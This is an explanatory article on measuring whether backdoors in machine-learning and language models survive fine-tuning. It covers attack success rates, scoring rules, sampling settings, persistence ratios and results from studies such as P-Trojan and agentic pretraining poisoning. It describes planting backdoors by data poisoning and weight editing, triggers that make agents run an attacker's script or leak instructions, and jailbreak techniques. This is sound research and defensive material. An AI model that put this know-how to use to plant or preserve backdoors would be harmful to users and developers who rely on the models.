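# Measuring whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

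## What does it mean for a backdoor to survive fine-tuning?

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters, a pattern in an image or a condition such as the length of the text. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to produce, perhaps a wrong label or a harmful command. On other inputs the model works normally. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually to fit it to a new task. People often fine-tune a downloaded model before they use it, and a backdoor already in the model may or may not still work afterwards. If it does, researchers say it has survived, or persisted.

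Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, built backdoors into sentiment classifiers, which are models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were rare letter pairs such as "cf". One test sentence complains of a "lifeless movie", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being positive. With the trigger in the sentence and the backdoor in the model, that rose to 100%.

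The owner of such a classifier is unlikely to notice the backdoor. Ordinary reviews do not contain "cf", so testing on them shows ordinary accuracy. Searching for the trigger does not help much either. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that a language model's vocabulary has about fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) and that a trigger can be several tokens long. Two tokens already allow 2.5 billion candidates. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can add it to a few hundred negative reviews and count how many the classifier labels positive. The share labeled positive is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the starting point for nearly all work on survival.

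### Two ways of planting a backdoor

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, took photographs of American traffic signs, added copies in which a stop sign had a small sticker, and labelled those copies as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the mixture classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a network trained only on clean images. For the film reviews, the equivalent is a set of negative reviews that contain "cf" and are labelled "positive".

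Poisoning does not require access to the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could only slip documents into the web text used for pretraining, a language model's first and longest stage of training. The attacker controlled 0.1% of that text, did not know how the model was built and had no influence on later training.

The other way to plant a backdoor is to edit the weights, the numbers inside the model that training normally sets. The attacker takes a finished model, calculates a change to a small part of it that links the trigger to the target behaviour, and applies that change. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserted a backdoor much as one might insert a fact into the model's memory, and needed only 15 example texts and about two minutes. Unlike poisoning web text, this method requires access to the model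 itself.

Researchers don't use the names for these methods consistently. Kurita and colleagues call their method weight poisoning, although it consists largely of training with a modified objective, and Li and colleagues use the same term for fine-tuning on poisoned data. The method name in a results table is therefore a poor guide to what the attacker did.

### From the clean model to the fine-tuned one

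In the simplest case, measuring survival involves three states of one model. An attacker plants a backdoor in a clean model and publishes the result, the released model. A user then trains the released model on their own data, producing the fine-tuned model. If the data contain no poisoned examples, this training is called clean fine-tuning, whether or not the user meant to remove anything. Only the user changes the model after its release, so a test of survival compares the released model with the fine-tuned one.

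Real pipelines often have more steps. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) follows a model through four states, because the developer in its setup trains the model twice after receiving it. When pretraining itself is poisoned, there is no earlier clean state to compare against, so researchers train a separate model without the poison.

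Three kinds of later training recur in this literature. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to given prompts. In preference training, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to learn from preferences without RL, but developers now often use both. *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) gives SFT, then DPO, then RL as the usual sequence. The film-review classifier needs only SFT, while a chatbot, or an agent that runs commands on a computer, may go through all three.

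### Why clean training can erase a behaviour it never touches

Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even though the new film reviews do not contain "cf", so no example corrects the model's response to it. Many of the weights that turn "cf" into a positive verdict also turn "lifeless" into a negative one, and training that adjusts them for "lifeless" can disrupt the response to "cf". This loss of old behaviour through new training is called catastrophic forgetting, and Kurita and colleagues describe its effect on a backdoor with a short calculation.

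Let $L_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the target behaviour on triggered inputs, and let $L_c$ be the loss on the user's clean task. One small step of clean training moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient of $L_c$, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$. The effect on the backdoor is approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta \nabla L_c) - L_b(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c .$$

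The effect of a clean training step on the backdoor depends on the dot product of the two gradients. If it is negative, the step that improves the clean task raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the same step strengthens the backdoor, even though the user has never seen the trigger. If it is close to zero, the step has little effect on the backdoor.

It might be close to zero for several reasons. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes image classifiers in which the neurons that carry the backdoor are inactive on clean images, so they receive almost no gradient and fine-tuning hardly changes them. Rare trigger words are protected in a similar way, according to Kurita and colleagues, because the model's internal representation of a word changes little if the word almost never occurs in the new data. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) gives a reason that doesn't depend on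 the trigger. A model that already performs its task almost perfectly learns little from more clean data for that task, so its weights barely move.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared two backdoors in a small language model that classified film reviews. The similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.20 for the first backdoor and 0.60 for the second. After clean fine-tuning, the first backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 70%, while the second's stayed at 100%. As expected, the backdoor with the higher similarity survived better, but by the formula neither ASR should have fallen, because both similarities were positive. The formula covers one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients only at the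 model's last layer rather than across all its weights. The formula therefore explains why clean training can either weaken or strengthen a backdoor, but it does not predict the effect of a whole training run.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). Training then ends at the same point wherever it starts, so starting from a poisoned model makes no difference. The loss of a neural network does not have this shape, so fine-tuning can end at one of many good solutions, some of which may still contain the backdoor.

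Clean training can even raise a backdoor's ASR. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining text of models that they later trained as command-line agents. The ASR was low straight after pretraining because the models did not yet know the conversation format used in the test. Clean SFT taught them the format and the ASR rose, so a test run only before SFT would have wrongly suggested that the poisoning had failed. In their largest model, with a trigger made of ordinary file paths, the ASR was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL, where a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

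### How survival became something to measure

Early studies mostly tested whether a backdoor worked at release. *BadNets* is typical, but it also contains one of the first tests of survival. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, a sticker. A network with no backdoor in its history scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the backdoor rather than from the sticker obscuring the sign. The backdoor survived as a general loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger, and the attack in this test did not aim at one particular wrong answer.

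In 2020, Kurita and colleagues focused on later fine-tuning and observed that previous attacks had poisoned the final weights, which the victim would use unchanged. Six years later, Cui and colleagues wrote that most earlier work had still evaluated backdoors only at release.

Measuring a backdoor again after fine-tuning matters in practice because many developers now build on somebody else's model. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the makers of the coding tool Cursor built from the openly available Kimi K2.5 through more pretraining, a short phase of SFT and large-scale RL. Nobody suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. But a developer in that position controls only the training that happens after the download, and an ASR measured at release was not measured on the model that the developer will ship.

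Researchers do not agree on what "survive" requires. In the pretraining study, Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with unpoisoned models. Cui and colleagues calculate a persistence ratio by dividing the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR at release. Zhan and colleagues use the remaining ASR itself. These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same result. For example, SFT cut the ASR of Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter coding agent from 100% to 7%. The backdoor lost nearly all of its strength as measured by the ratio, but it survived by Zhang and colleagues' standard, provided that a model without the backdoor would not issue the same command. A 7% ASR may also be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files.

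### Three questions behind the same numbers

An ASR before fine-tuning and an ASR after it can serve quite different inquiries, and studies do not always keep them apart.

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning happens to remove a backdoor the developer doesn't suspect, an experiment has to use fine-tuning that resembles what developers really do. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a test of this sort on a model with a backdoor that makes it leak its confidential instructions. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, lowered the ASR to about 40%. The model sorted articles about as well as one that had never had a backdoor, so its performance on the task would not have given a developer reason to check for one.

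In deliberate cleaning, the defender can choose the training for its effect on backdoors, but ordinary fine-tuning can also remove them. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that when users trained an image classifier on top of a downloaded encoder, conventional fine-tuning of the whole model removed backdoors within a few passes through the data. This required no extra training, since the users had to fine-tune anyway. In another setting, conventional fine-tuning did not always work, and the study proposes a special removal procedure. Judging whether such a procedure succeeds requires knowing what plain training would have achieved alone. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) therefore includes a control model trained on the same kind of text without any removal examples.

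Cleaning can also change a backdoor without removing it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied defenders who do not know the trigger. These defenders plant a backdoor of their own, hoping to overwrite the hidden one, and then train their own away. The planting step is not clean fine-tuning, since its data contain a trigger. Planting alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others persisted in full or in part, and in some cases the old trigger now set off the response the defender had planted.

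To compare how durable different kinds of backdoor are, every model has to go through the same fine-tuning. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) fine-tuned networks trained on German traffic signs on Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one built into the structure of the network remained. A "handcrafted" backdoor, which an attacker makes by altering the weights directly, vanished after a single pass through the data. Cui and colleagues found nearly the reverse for poisoned and edited backdoors. In a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, clean fine-tuning took a poisoned-data backdoor from 46% to 0%, while one planted by weight editing went from 53% to 54%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models, tasks and editing techniques were all different, but together they rule out a general claim that edited backdoors last longer,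 or less long, than poisoned ones.

Cui and colleagues' experiments also show how easily a test of one kind of survival can be mistaken for a test of another. They fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as a defender might, and then on programming and arithmetic problems, as an ordinary user might. The ASR after the second round doesn't measure the effect of ordinary adaptation alone, because the models had already been through the cleaning round and the second round still included some film reviews to preserve the old skill. For the most durable backdoor in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the final ASR was 100% with those reviews in the second round and 67% without them.

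## What counts as a successful attack?

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which inputs the researchers tested and which outputs they counted as successes. If either changes between the test at release and the test after clean fine-tuning, the ASR can rise or fall even if the backdoor hasn't changed.

### Attack success rate and false triggering rate

Suppose researchers have $n$ test inputs. Write $x_i$ for one of them, $x_i \oplus t$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $f$ for the model. A scoring rule $J$ gives 1 if an output shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is

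$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_i \oplus t)\big),$$

and the false triggering rate (FTR) is the same average without the trigger:

$$\text{FTR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(f(x_i)\big).$$

Zhan and colleagues estimate both rates for their coding agent on 100 inputs with the trigger and the same 100 without it. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) calls the FTR the "false positive rate".

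A high ASR is evidence of a backdoor only when the FTR is low. One of the spam filters that Kurita and colleagues backdoored let through 97.1% of the spam that contained their trigger words. But its macro F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight) on clean email was only 41.0, against 99.0 for a filter with no backdoor. This suggests that the filter classified nearly every email as legitimate, in which case the trigger contributed little to the 97.1%. Measuring the FTR on spam without the trigger words would show whether that was the case.

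The clean inputs should differ from the triggered ones only in the trigger. In one test, Hu and colleagues put the trigger in a short block of text, such as a chat message, that follows a request for a shell command. To measure false triggering, they kept the block and replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier. If they had used the request alone, a difference between the rates on triggered and clean inputs might have come from the extra text.

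### Inputs that already have the target answer

In the film-review example, the target label is "positive". Suppose a classifier without a backdoor correctly labels 45 of 50 positive reviews and 45 of 50 negative ones. With "cf" added to all 100 reviews, it will still label about 50 of them positive, including 5 negative reviews that it mislabels. Counting all 100 reviews therefore gives an ASR of 50%. Counting only the negative reviews gives 10%, which is the classifier's ordinary error rate.

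Kurita and colleagues built this restriction into their measure in 2020 and called it the label flip rate (LFR). For the film reviews it is

$$\text{LFR} = \frac{\text{triggered negative reviews classified as positive}}{\text{all triggered negative reviews}} .$$

Even with this restriction, a model without a backdoor does not score zero. The clean models in the same study had an LFR of 4.2% on film reviews, 7.3% on toxic posts and 0.4% on spam. These are ordinary mistakes, and their number depends on the fine-tuning. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the clean model's LFR was 6.3% on film reviews and 13.9% on toxic posts. Film-review classifiers with the weakest backdoors had an LFR of 10.3% after the same fine-tuning. That is only four points above the clean model's rate, so comparing it with zero would overstate how much of the backdoor survived.

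Tests of text generators need the same care, because some prompts can elicit the target behaviour without any trigger. Hu and colleagues studied agents with a backdoor that makes them download and run an attacker's script. In the tests that used a rare string as the trigger, they therefore excluded prompts that asked the agent to download or install something. They also gave every triggered prompt to models trained without poisoned data, and none produced the malicious command. If the target behaviour is a refusal, researchers must also exclude prompts that the model would refuse anyway.

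### Recognising the target behaviour

Scoring an attack on a classifier means checking whether the model's label matches the attacker's target. When a model writes text, researchers have to decide which outputs count as success, and their rules differ even within one study. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* uses three rules, one for each task, and calls each result the attack success rate (ASR). An attack succeeds if the model answers "safe" when checking code for security flaws, includes the attacker's web address when writing comments on code, or produces a pattern typical of one of two known vulnerabilities when writing code.

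The simplest rule is exact matching, which counts an attack as successful if the output contains a fixed string. It works only if the model repeats the string word for word, and further training can change the wording. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained "teacher" models to refuse with one fixed sentence when a trigger appeared, then trained "student" models to imitate the teachers on other data. This process, called distillation, differs from fine-tuning the backdoored model itself, but it raises the same scoring problem. Every student had an ASR of 0.0% under exact matching, but one had learned to refuse in its own words. When a judge model (another language model) classified each response as a refusal or not, that student's refusal rate was 85.5% on triggered prompts and only 4% on clean ones.

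Looser matching did not solve the problem. Ignoring capitals and punctuation made no difference, and searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed some refusals and flagged ordinary answers. Exact matching had agreed with the judge to within one percentage point on the teachers, so a scoring rule can work on the released model and still fail on the model produced by later training. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 responses.

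Whether 0.0% or 85.5% is the right figure depends on what the attacker wants. The attack has failed if the attacker needs that exact sentence, but it has mostly succeeded if the attacker wants the model to stop helping. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that a comparison of ASRs can go wrong either because the rates measure different things or because one of them measures its target badly. Exact matching is a valid way to check whether the model produces the sentence, but a poor way to measure how often it refuses.

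When the target is a command, a program can check for the parts that make it harmful. Hu and colleagues count an output if it contains a command that fetches the attacker's script and passes it to the shell, whatever optional settings the model adds. The attacker's address alone does not count. A judge model then rated samples of the counted outputs, classifying 98.5% as working commands for one trigger and 93.7% for another. Because the samples came only from counted outputs, this check can't reveal malicious commands written in a form that the program misses.

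Broad targets, such as complying with a harmful request, usually need a judge, and judges disagree. The clearest evidence comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight jailbreak methods in three ways. Translating the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% of the time when a judge had to find the answer specific and convincing, which moved the method from first place to last. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English.

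Which rule is stricter can also depend on the attack. In 150 cases using a method that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, a trained classifier found no successes, while the judge found 56. The same problem arises with a backdoor that switches off refusals. If researchers change the judge after fine-tuning, they cannot tell whether a change in the success rate comes from the new judge or from the training.

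The scoring rule may also have to account for what models do without a backdoor. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) studies backdoors that lead a model's reasoning from one problem to another. An attack counts as successful only if the reasoning ends on the attacker's problem, so a brief mention is not enough. Reasoning that moves to an unrelated problem does not count either, because models without the backdoor do this too.

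Some percentages that look like an ASR are average scores rather than shares of successful attacks. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge to rate how negative each output is from 0 to 10, then converts the ratings to percentages. An average of 50% could mean that every output scored 5, or that half scored 10 and half scored 0. The difference matters to an attacker and to anyone comparing the figure with an ASR of 50%.

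### Scoring by probability

Researchers can also measure how probable the target text is for the model without waiting for the model to write it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a target text of $m$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ after an input $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model assigns every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean the text is less likely under the model. If adding the trigger lowers the perplexity of the target, the model still links the two, even if it rarely or never produces the target in full. Perplexity can therefore show a backdoor weakening while the ASR stays at 100% or 0%.

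Perplexity is hard to translate into a success rate, though. Mansurov and colleagues report the average log-probability per token, which converts directly to perplexity. For the fixed refusal sentence, their two kinds of teacher averaged −0.27 and −0.49 on clean prompts, or perplexities of about 1.3 and 1.6. With the trigger, the average was close to 0, a perplexity of about 1. The sentence therefore looked fairly likely even without the trigger, yet the teachers refused no more than 5.5% of clean prompts. This is probably because the rest of a stock sentence is easy to predict once it has begun, so the average hides how improbable the first words were.

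Perplexity also shares the weakness of exact matching, because it scores only one wording. The students therefore scored far below the teachers on the fixed sentence, even in the group whose best member refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. Zhan and colleagues use a related quantity, the backdoor loss on the target command, to describe how strong a backdoor is at release, but they judge its survival by ASR.

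### A removal method that looked 95% effective

In 2026 a researcher working alone tested how much exact matching affects claims about removing backdoors. The two removal methods come from the earlier paper *Backdoor Attribution* and intervene in a finished model without training it further. One switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that contribute most to the backdoor. The other combines those heads' activity into a "backdoor vector" and subtracts it at one layer. The researcher planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat that made the models answer with a fixed apology instead of helping whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024".

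Subtracting the vector at layer 20 brought Llama-2's exact-match ASR below 5%, an apparent removal of 95%. But 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that", a slightly shorter version of the same apology. Switching off 32 heads in Llama-2 left an exact-match ASR of 65% to 70%, an apparent removal of about 30%. Many of the answers counted as failures were also rewordings, such as "We are sorry" in place of "I am sorry".

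The researcher then had a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. From this came a new measure, the behavioural attack success rate (BASR):

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered prompts after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor's effect}} .$$

With the vector subtracted from Llama-2, 30.47% of the answers were good, against an expected 65.63%. The BASR therefore fell from 100% before the intervention to $1 - 0.3047/0.6563$, or 53.6%, which makes the removal 46% effective, not 95%. On Qwen2.5, the removal was 28% effective, not the apparent 75%. With the heads switched off in Llama-2, about 99% of attacks still succeeded under the new classification, so the removal was 1% effective, not the apparent 30%.

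The drop from 95% to 46% may understate the problem. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 scored best on exact matching, but subtracting it at layer 11 produced good answers most often. The 46% appears to come from layer 11. Good answers were about ten times rarer at layer 20, so by the same formula, the setting that looked 95% effective would have been only about 5% effective.

The BASR counts every lost good answer against the removal method, whatever the cause. An intervention that erased the backdoor completely but left the model giving wrong answers would still have a high BASR. Qwen2.5 gave more wrong answers after the interventions, so its 28% BASR combines what remained of the backdoor with damage from the removal. The share of refusals is a better measure of whether this particular backdoor survived, while the BASR measures more broadly whether the model is back to normal.

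The judge's labels are reasonably well supported. The researcher labelled 280 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After reviewing the 24 disagreements, the researcher decided that the judge was wrong on 13 and the human labels were wrong on 11, which gives the judge an accuracy of 95.4%. The 91.4% figure is safer, because the same person settled the disagreements after reading the judge's reasoning.

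These results come from one author who tested two models without fine-tuning them, so they don't show how much to correct an exact-match ASR after clean fine-tuning. But the error isn't limited to interventions, since Mansurov and colleagues also found it in models that had learned through training.

### When fine-tuning changes the possible outputs

Sometimes the target behaviour no longer exists after fine-tuning. If a user retrains the film-review classifier to award one to five stars, the label "positive" disappears, and the original ASR becomes undefined, not zero. Researchers have to decide before the test which of the new outputs correspond to the old target, for instance whether three stars count as "positive".

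*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* dealt with this problem in 2022, when it tested whether backdoors carried over from German traffic signs to Belgian ones. The researchers kept only ten sign classes that the two datasets shared, so every German label had a Belgian counterpart. They also dropped the single target class. They counted any wrong answer to a triggered image as a success for the attacker, and measured accuracy on triggered images instead of ASR.

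Low accuracy on triggered images can also mean that the network is poor at the task, so the study divided accuracy without the trigger by accuracy with it. On a standard set of everyday images, before any fine-tuning, a network with no backdoor scored 81.4% without the trigger and 77.8% with it, a ratio of 1.05. A network backdoored with poisoned data scored 81.2% and 10.1%, a ratio of about 8. The images fell into ten classes, so a network that puts every triggered image into the same class still gets about a tenth of them right by chance. With fewer classes, that share would be higher, and an equally strong backdoor would have a lower ratio.

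In the traffic-sign test, the backdoor built into the network's structure sent all triggered signs to one class, but that class changed occasionally during fine-tuning. Accuracy on triggered signs shifted slightly each time, presumably because some signs were more common in the test set than others. The backdoor remained as strong as before, but an ASR tied to the original class would have dropped sharply at the first change.

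Accuracy on triggered inputs can overstate a backdoor's survival. If the trigger no longer produces the attacker's target label but still causes errors, the backdoor counts as surviving by this measure and as gone by attack success rate (ASR). The Swedish-sign result in *BadNets*, where the trigger lowered accuracy in general, therefore cannot be compared with that study's figure of more than 90% for stop signs classified as speed limits.

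### One attempt or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a triggered prompt may produce the target behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@$k$ is the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, then

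$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{32}$, or about 48%. The same backdoor can look almost gone or still effective depending on how many attempts the researchers allow.

Hu and colleagues report both measures for their agents after the last stage of clean training. The figures below are averages over three training runs for their more effective way of writing the poisoned documents.

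| Trigger | Model size (parameters) | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file paths | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary file paths | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary file paths | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Pass@32 cannot be calculated from Pass@1, because prompts differ in how easily they trigger the backdoor. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, Pass@1 was 3.96%. The formula, which assumes that all prompts are equally susceptible, gives a Pass@32 of about 73%, but the measured value was 20.0%. All the successes came from a fifth of the prompts, which produced the malicious command about six times in 32 attempts on average. Nguyen and colleagues give the same warning about the formula in their work on jailbreaks.

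Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument fits an agent that retries the same request. If an agent instead encounters the trigger in 32 different tasks, drawn at random from the same population, each task is a new chance that the attack will work. In the run just described, the risk of at least one success would then be the 73% from the formula, not 20%. Similarly, Zhan and colleagues found 2 successes in 100 in one test of their 7-billion-parameter agent. If that 2% rate is accurate, the odds of at least one malicious command over 32 such tasks would be roughly even.

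Allowing more attempts can also make a change look smaller. Between SFT and the end of RL, Pass@1 for the 1.7-billion-parameter agent with the file-path trigger fell from 14.1% to 10.9%, a loss of nearly a quarter. Its Pass@32 fell from 55.9% to 51.9%, a loss of about 7%. Pass@1 is therefore more sensitive to the effect of training on a backdoor that still works often, while Pass@32 is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

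Extra attempts also raise the rate of false alarms. In the tests where Hu and colleagues replaced the trigger with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of single outputs contained the malicious command, but up to 1.0% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. A judge that wrongly reports success on 1% of harmless outputs would, by the formula, find at least one success in 32 attempts on about 27% of prompts. A model without a backdoor can also produce some target behaviors if it gets enough attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, their judge counted no successes after one attempt per request, but counted successes on half of the requests after 100 attempts each. The reference model therefore has to get exactly as many attempts as the backdoored one.

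### Conditions that must not change between tests

The trigger's position in the input can greatly affect the ASR. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter agent with the trigger at random points in the interaction. After clean SFT, the ASR was 20% when the trigger again appeared at a random point and 2% when it appeared at the first possible point. The released model's ASR of 100% was measured with random positions, so comparing it with the 2% would attribute to fine-tuning a difference that may come partly from placement. In their 30-billion-parameter agent after RL, the first position gave the higher rate, 12% against 8%, but a gap that small could be chance with 100 inputs per test.

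Kurita and colleagues, by contrast, found that placement made almost no difference. They repeated their attack five times with the trigger word at different random positions, and the LFR was 100% every time. However, an LFR of 100% can't reveal whether some positions work better than others, and a difference could still appear once fine-tuning has weakened the backdoor. The number of triggers also has to stay the same. The same study put one trigger word into each film review of about 11 words, but 30 into each email of about 328 words.

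Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, can alone create or hide a change in the ASR. Suppose that, when the trigger is present, the model gives a malicious command a 60% probability and a single harmless alternative 40%, and fine-tuning reverses these probabilities. The ASR falls from 60% to 40% at temperature 1, where the model follows its own probabilities, but from 100% to 0% at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely option. Repeating an attempt at temperature 0 adds no information, because the output is always the same.

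Studies use quite different sampling settings. Mansurov and colleagues always took the most likely word, while Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* used a temperature of 1 when testing the backdoor, to give it the best chance of appearing, and 0 when measuring ordinary accuracy. The limit on output length also matters, because if fine-tuning teaches a model to explain itself at length first, the target behaviour may come after the cut-off. Mansurov and colleagues limited their models' output to 128 tokens, and Hu and colleagues limited theirs to 256.

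The test prompts should be new to the model, and the same prompts should be used before and after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs on topics and in styles that did not occur in the poisoned documents. For their largest model after SFT, ASR was 92.0% with file paths that had never appeared in the poison and 92.2% with paths that had, so the model had evidently learned the general pattern. But ASR can be similar on two sets of prompts at release and differ later. In the 2026 re-evaluation of removal methods, Qwen2.5's exact-match ASR started at 100% on prompts from the backdoor's training data and 99.2% on new ones. With 16 heads switched off, it was 93.8% on the old prompts and 84.8% on the new ones.

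Prompts from another source can test whether the backdoor generalises, but they may also expose weaknesses unrelated to the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues used one collection of harmful requests to plant backdoors that switch off refusals, and found that the triggers also worked on three other collections. But many of the thousands of other strings they tried in place of the trigger also had a high ASR, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. The backdoor training had made these models easier to jailbreak in general, so a high ASR after clean fine-tuning might reflect that weakness. Running the same requests with a random string in place of the trigger, before and after fine-tuning, would show how much of the ASR is due to the trigger.

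## How is persistence calculated from attack success before and after?

Suppose a backdoored classifier labels 80 of 100 negative film reviews as positive when they contain the trigger "cf", and 20 of them after clean fine-tuning. Researchers can summarise this as a persistence ratio of 25% (20/80), a drop of 60 percentage points, or a final attack success rate of 20%. These three measures can rank the same set of backdoors differently.

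Write $A_0$ for the ASR of the released model and $A_1$ for the ASR after clean fine-tuning. The persistence ratio $R$ and the absolute drop $D$ are

$$R = \frac{A_1}{A_0}, \qquad D = A_0 - A_1 .$$

The ratio measures how much of the original backdoor is left, so it suits comparisons of how durable different attacks are. The drop measures how much the training weakened the backdoor, which in the example is 60 fewer reviews in every 100 getting the attacker's label. The final ASR measures the danger in the model the user will deploy, regardless of how often the attack worked before training. *MetaBackdoor*'s figure of about 40% after fine-tuning on news articles is a final ASR.

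If every backdoor in a comparison has the same $A_0$, the three measures give the same ranking, so a defender who tries two cleaning procedures on one released model can use any of them. The rankings can disagree when the backdoors differ in strength at release, as they usually do when the attack methods differ.

### The P-Trojan experiments

Cui and colleagues measure backdoor survival mainly by the persistence ratio. They propose an attack called P-Trojan, designed to survive fine-tuning, and compare it with three other attacks on three small open models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. The models classified film reviews, and the trigger was supposed to make them reply "sorry, I cannot answer that".

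The four attacks differ mainly in where the trigger comes from. BadNet, named after the 2017 traffic-sign attack, puts a fixed string of rare tokens into some of the training reviews. BadNet-CE also poisons reviews, but uses a trigger optimised to make the target reply easy to learn. P-Trojan optimises the trigger so that the backdoor gradient resembles the gradient of the clean task. BadEdit edits the weights directly. The three poisoning attacks used the same share of poisoned examples (40%), the same number of training steps and, within each model, the same trigger length, so differences between their results come mostly from the choice of trigger. BadEdit differs from them in almost every respect.

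Each model then went through two rounds of fine-tuning, each with three passes through the data. The "cleanup" round used clean film reviews. The "cross-task" round used 5,000 arithmetic word problems and 467 programming exercises, plus some clean reviews for the two larger models. The table shows the ASR on film reviews, in per cent, at release and after each round.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
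|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 → 70 → 10 | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 → 91 → 15 | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| BadEdit | 69 → 48 → 51 | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

Cui and colleagues divide by the ASR at release in both rounds, so BadNet in the smallest model has a ratio of 70% after the cleanup round and 10% after the cross-task round. Dividing the second figure by the first would give 10/70, or 14%, which describes the cross-task round alone. Ratios for successive rounds multiply (0.70 × 0.143 = 0.10) and drops add up (30 + 60 = 90 points), so either convention works if researchers state which denominator they used.

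P-Trojan survives far better than the other poisoning attacks on any of the three measures. Comparisons that involve BadEdit are less straightforward.

### Equal ratios, unequal danger

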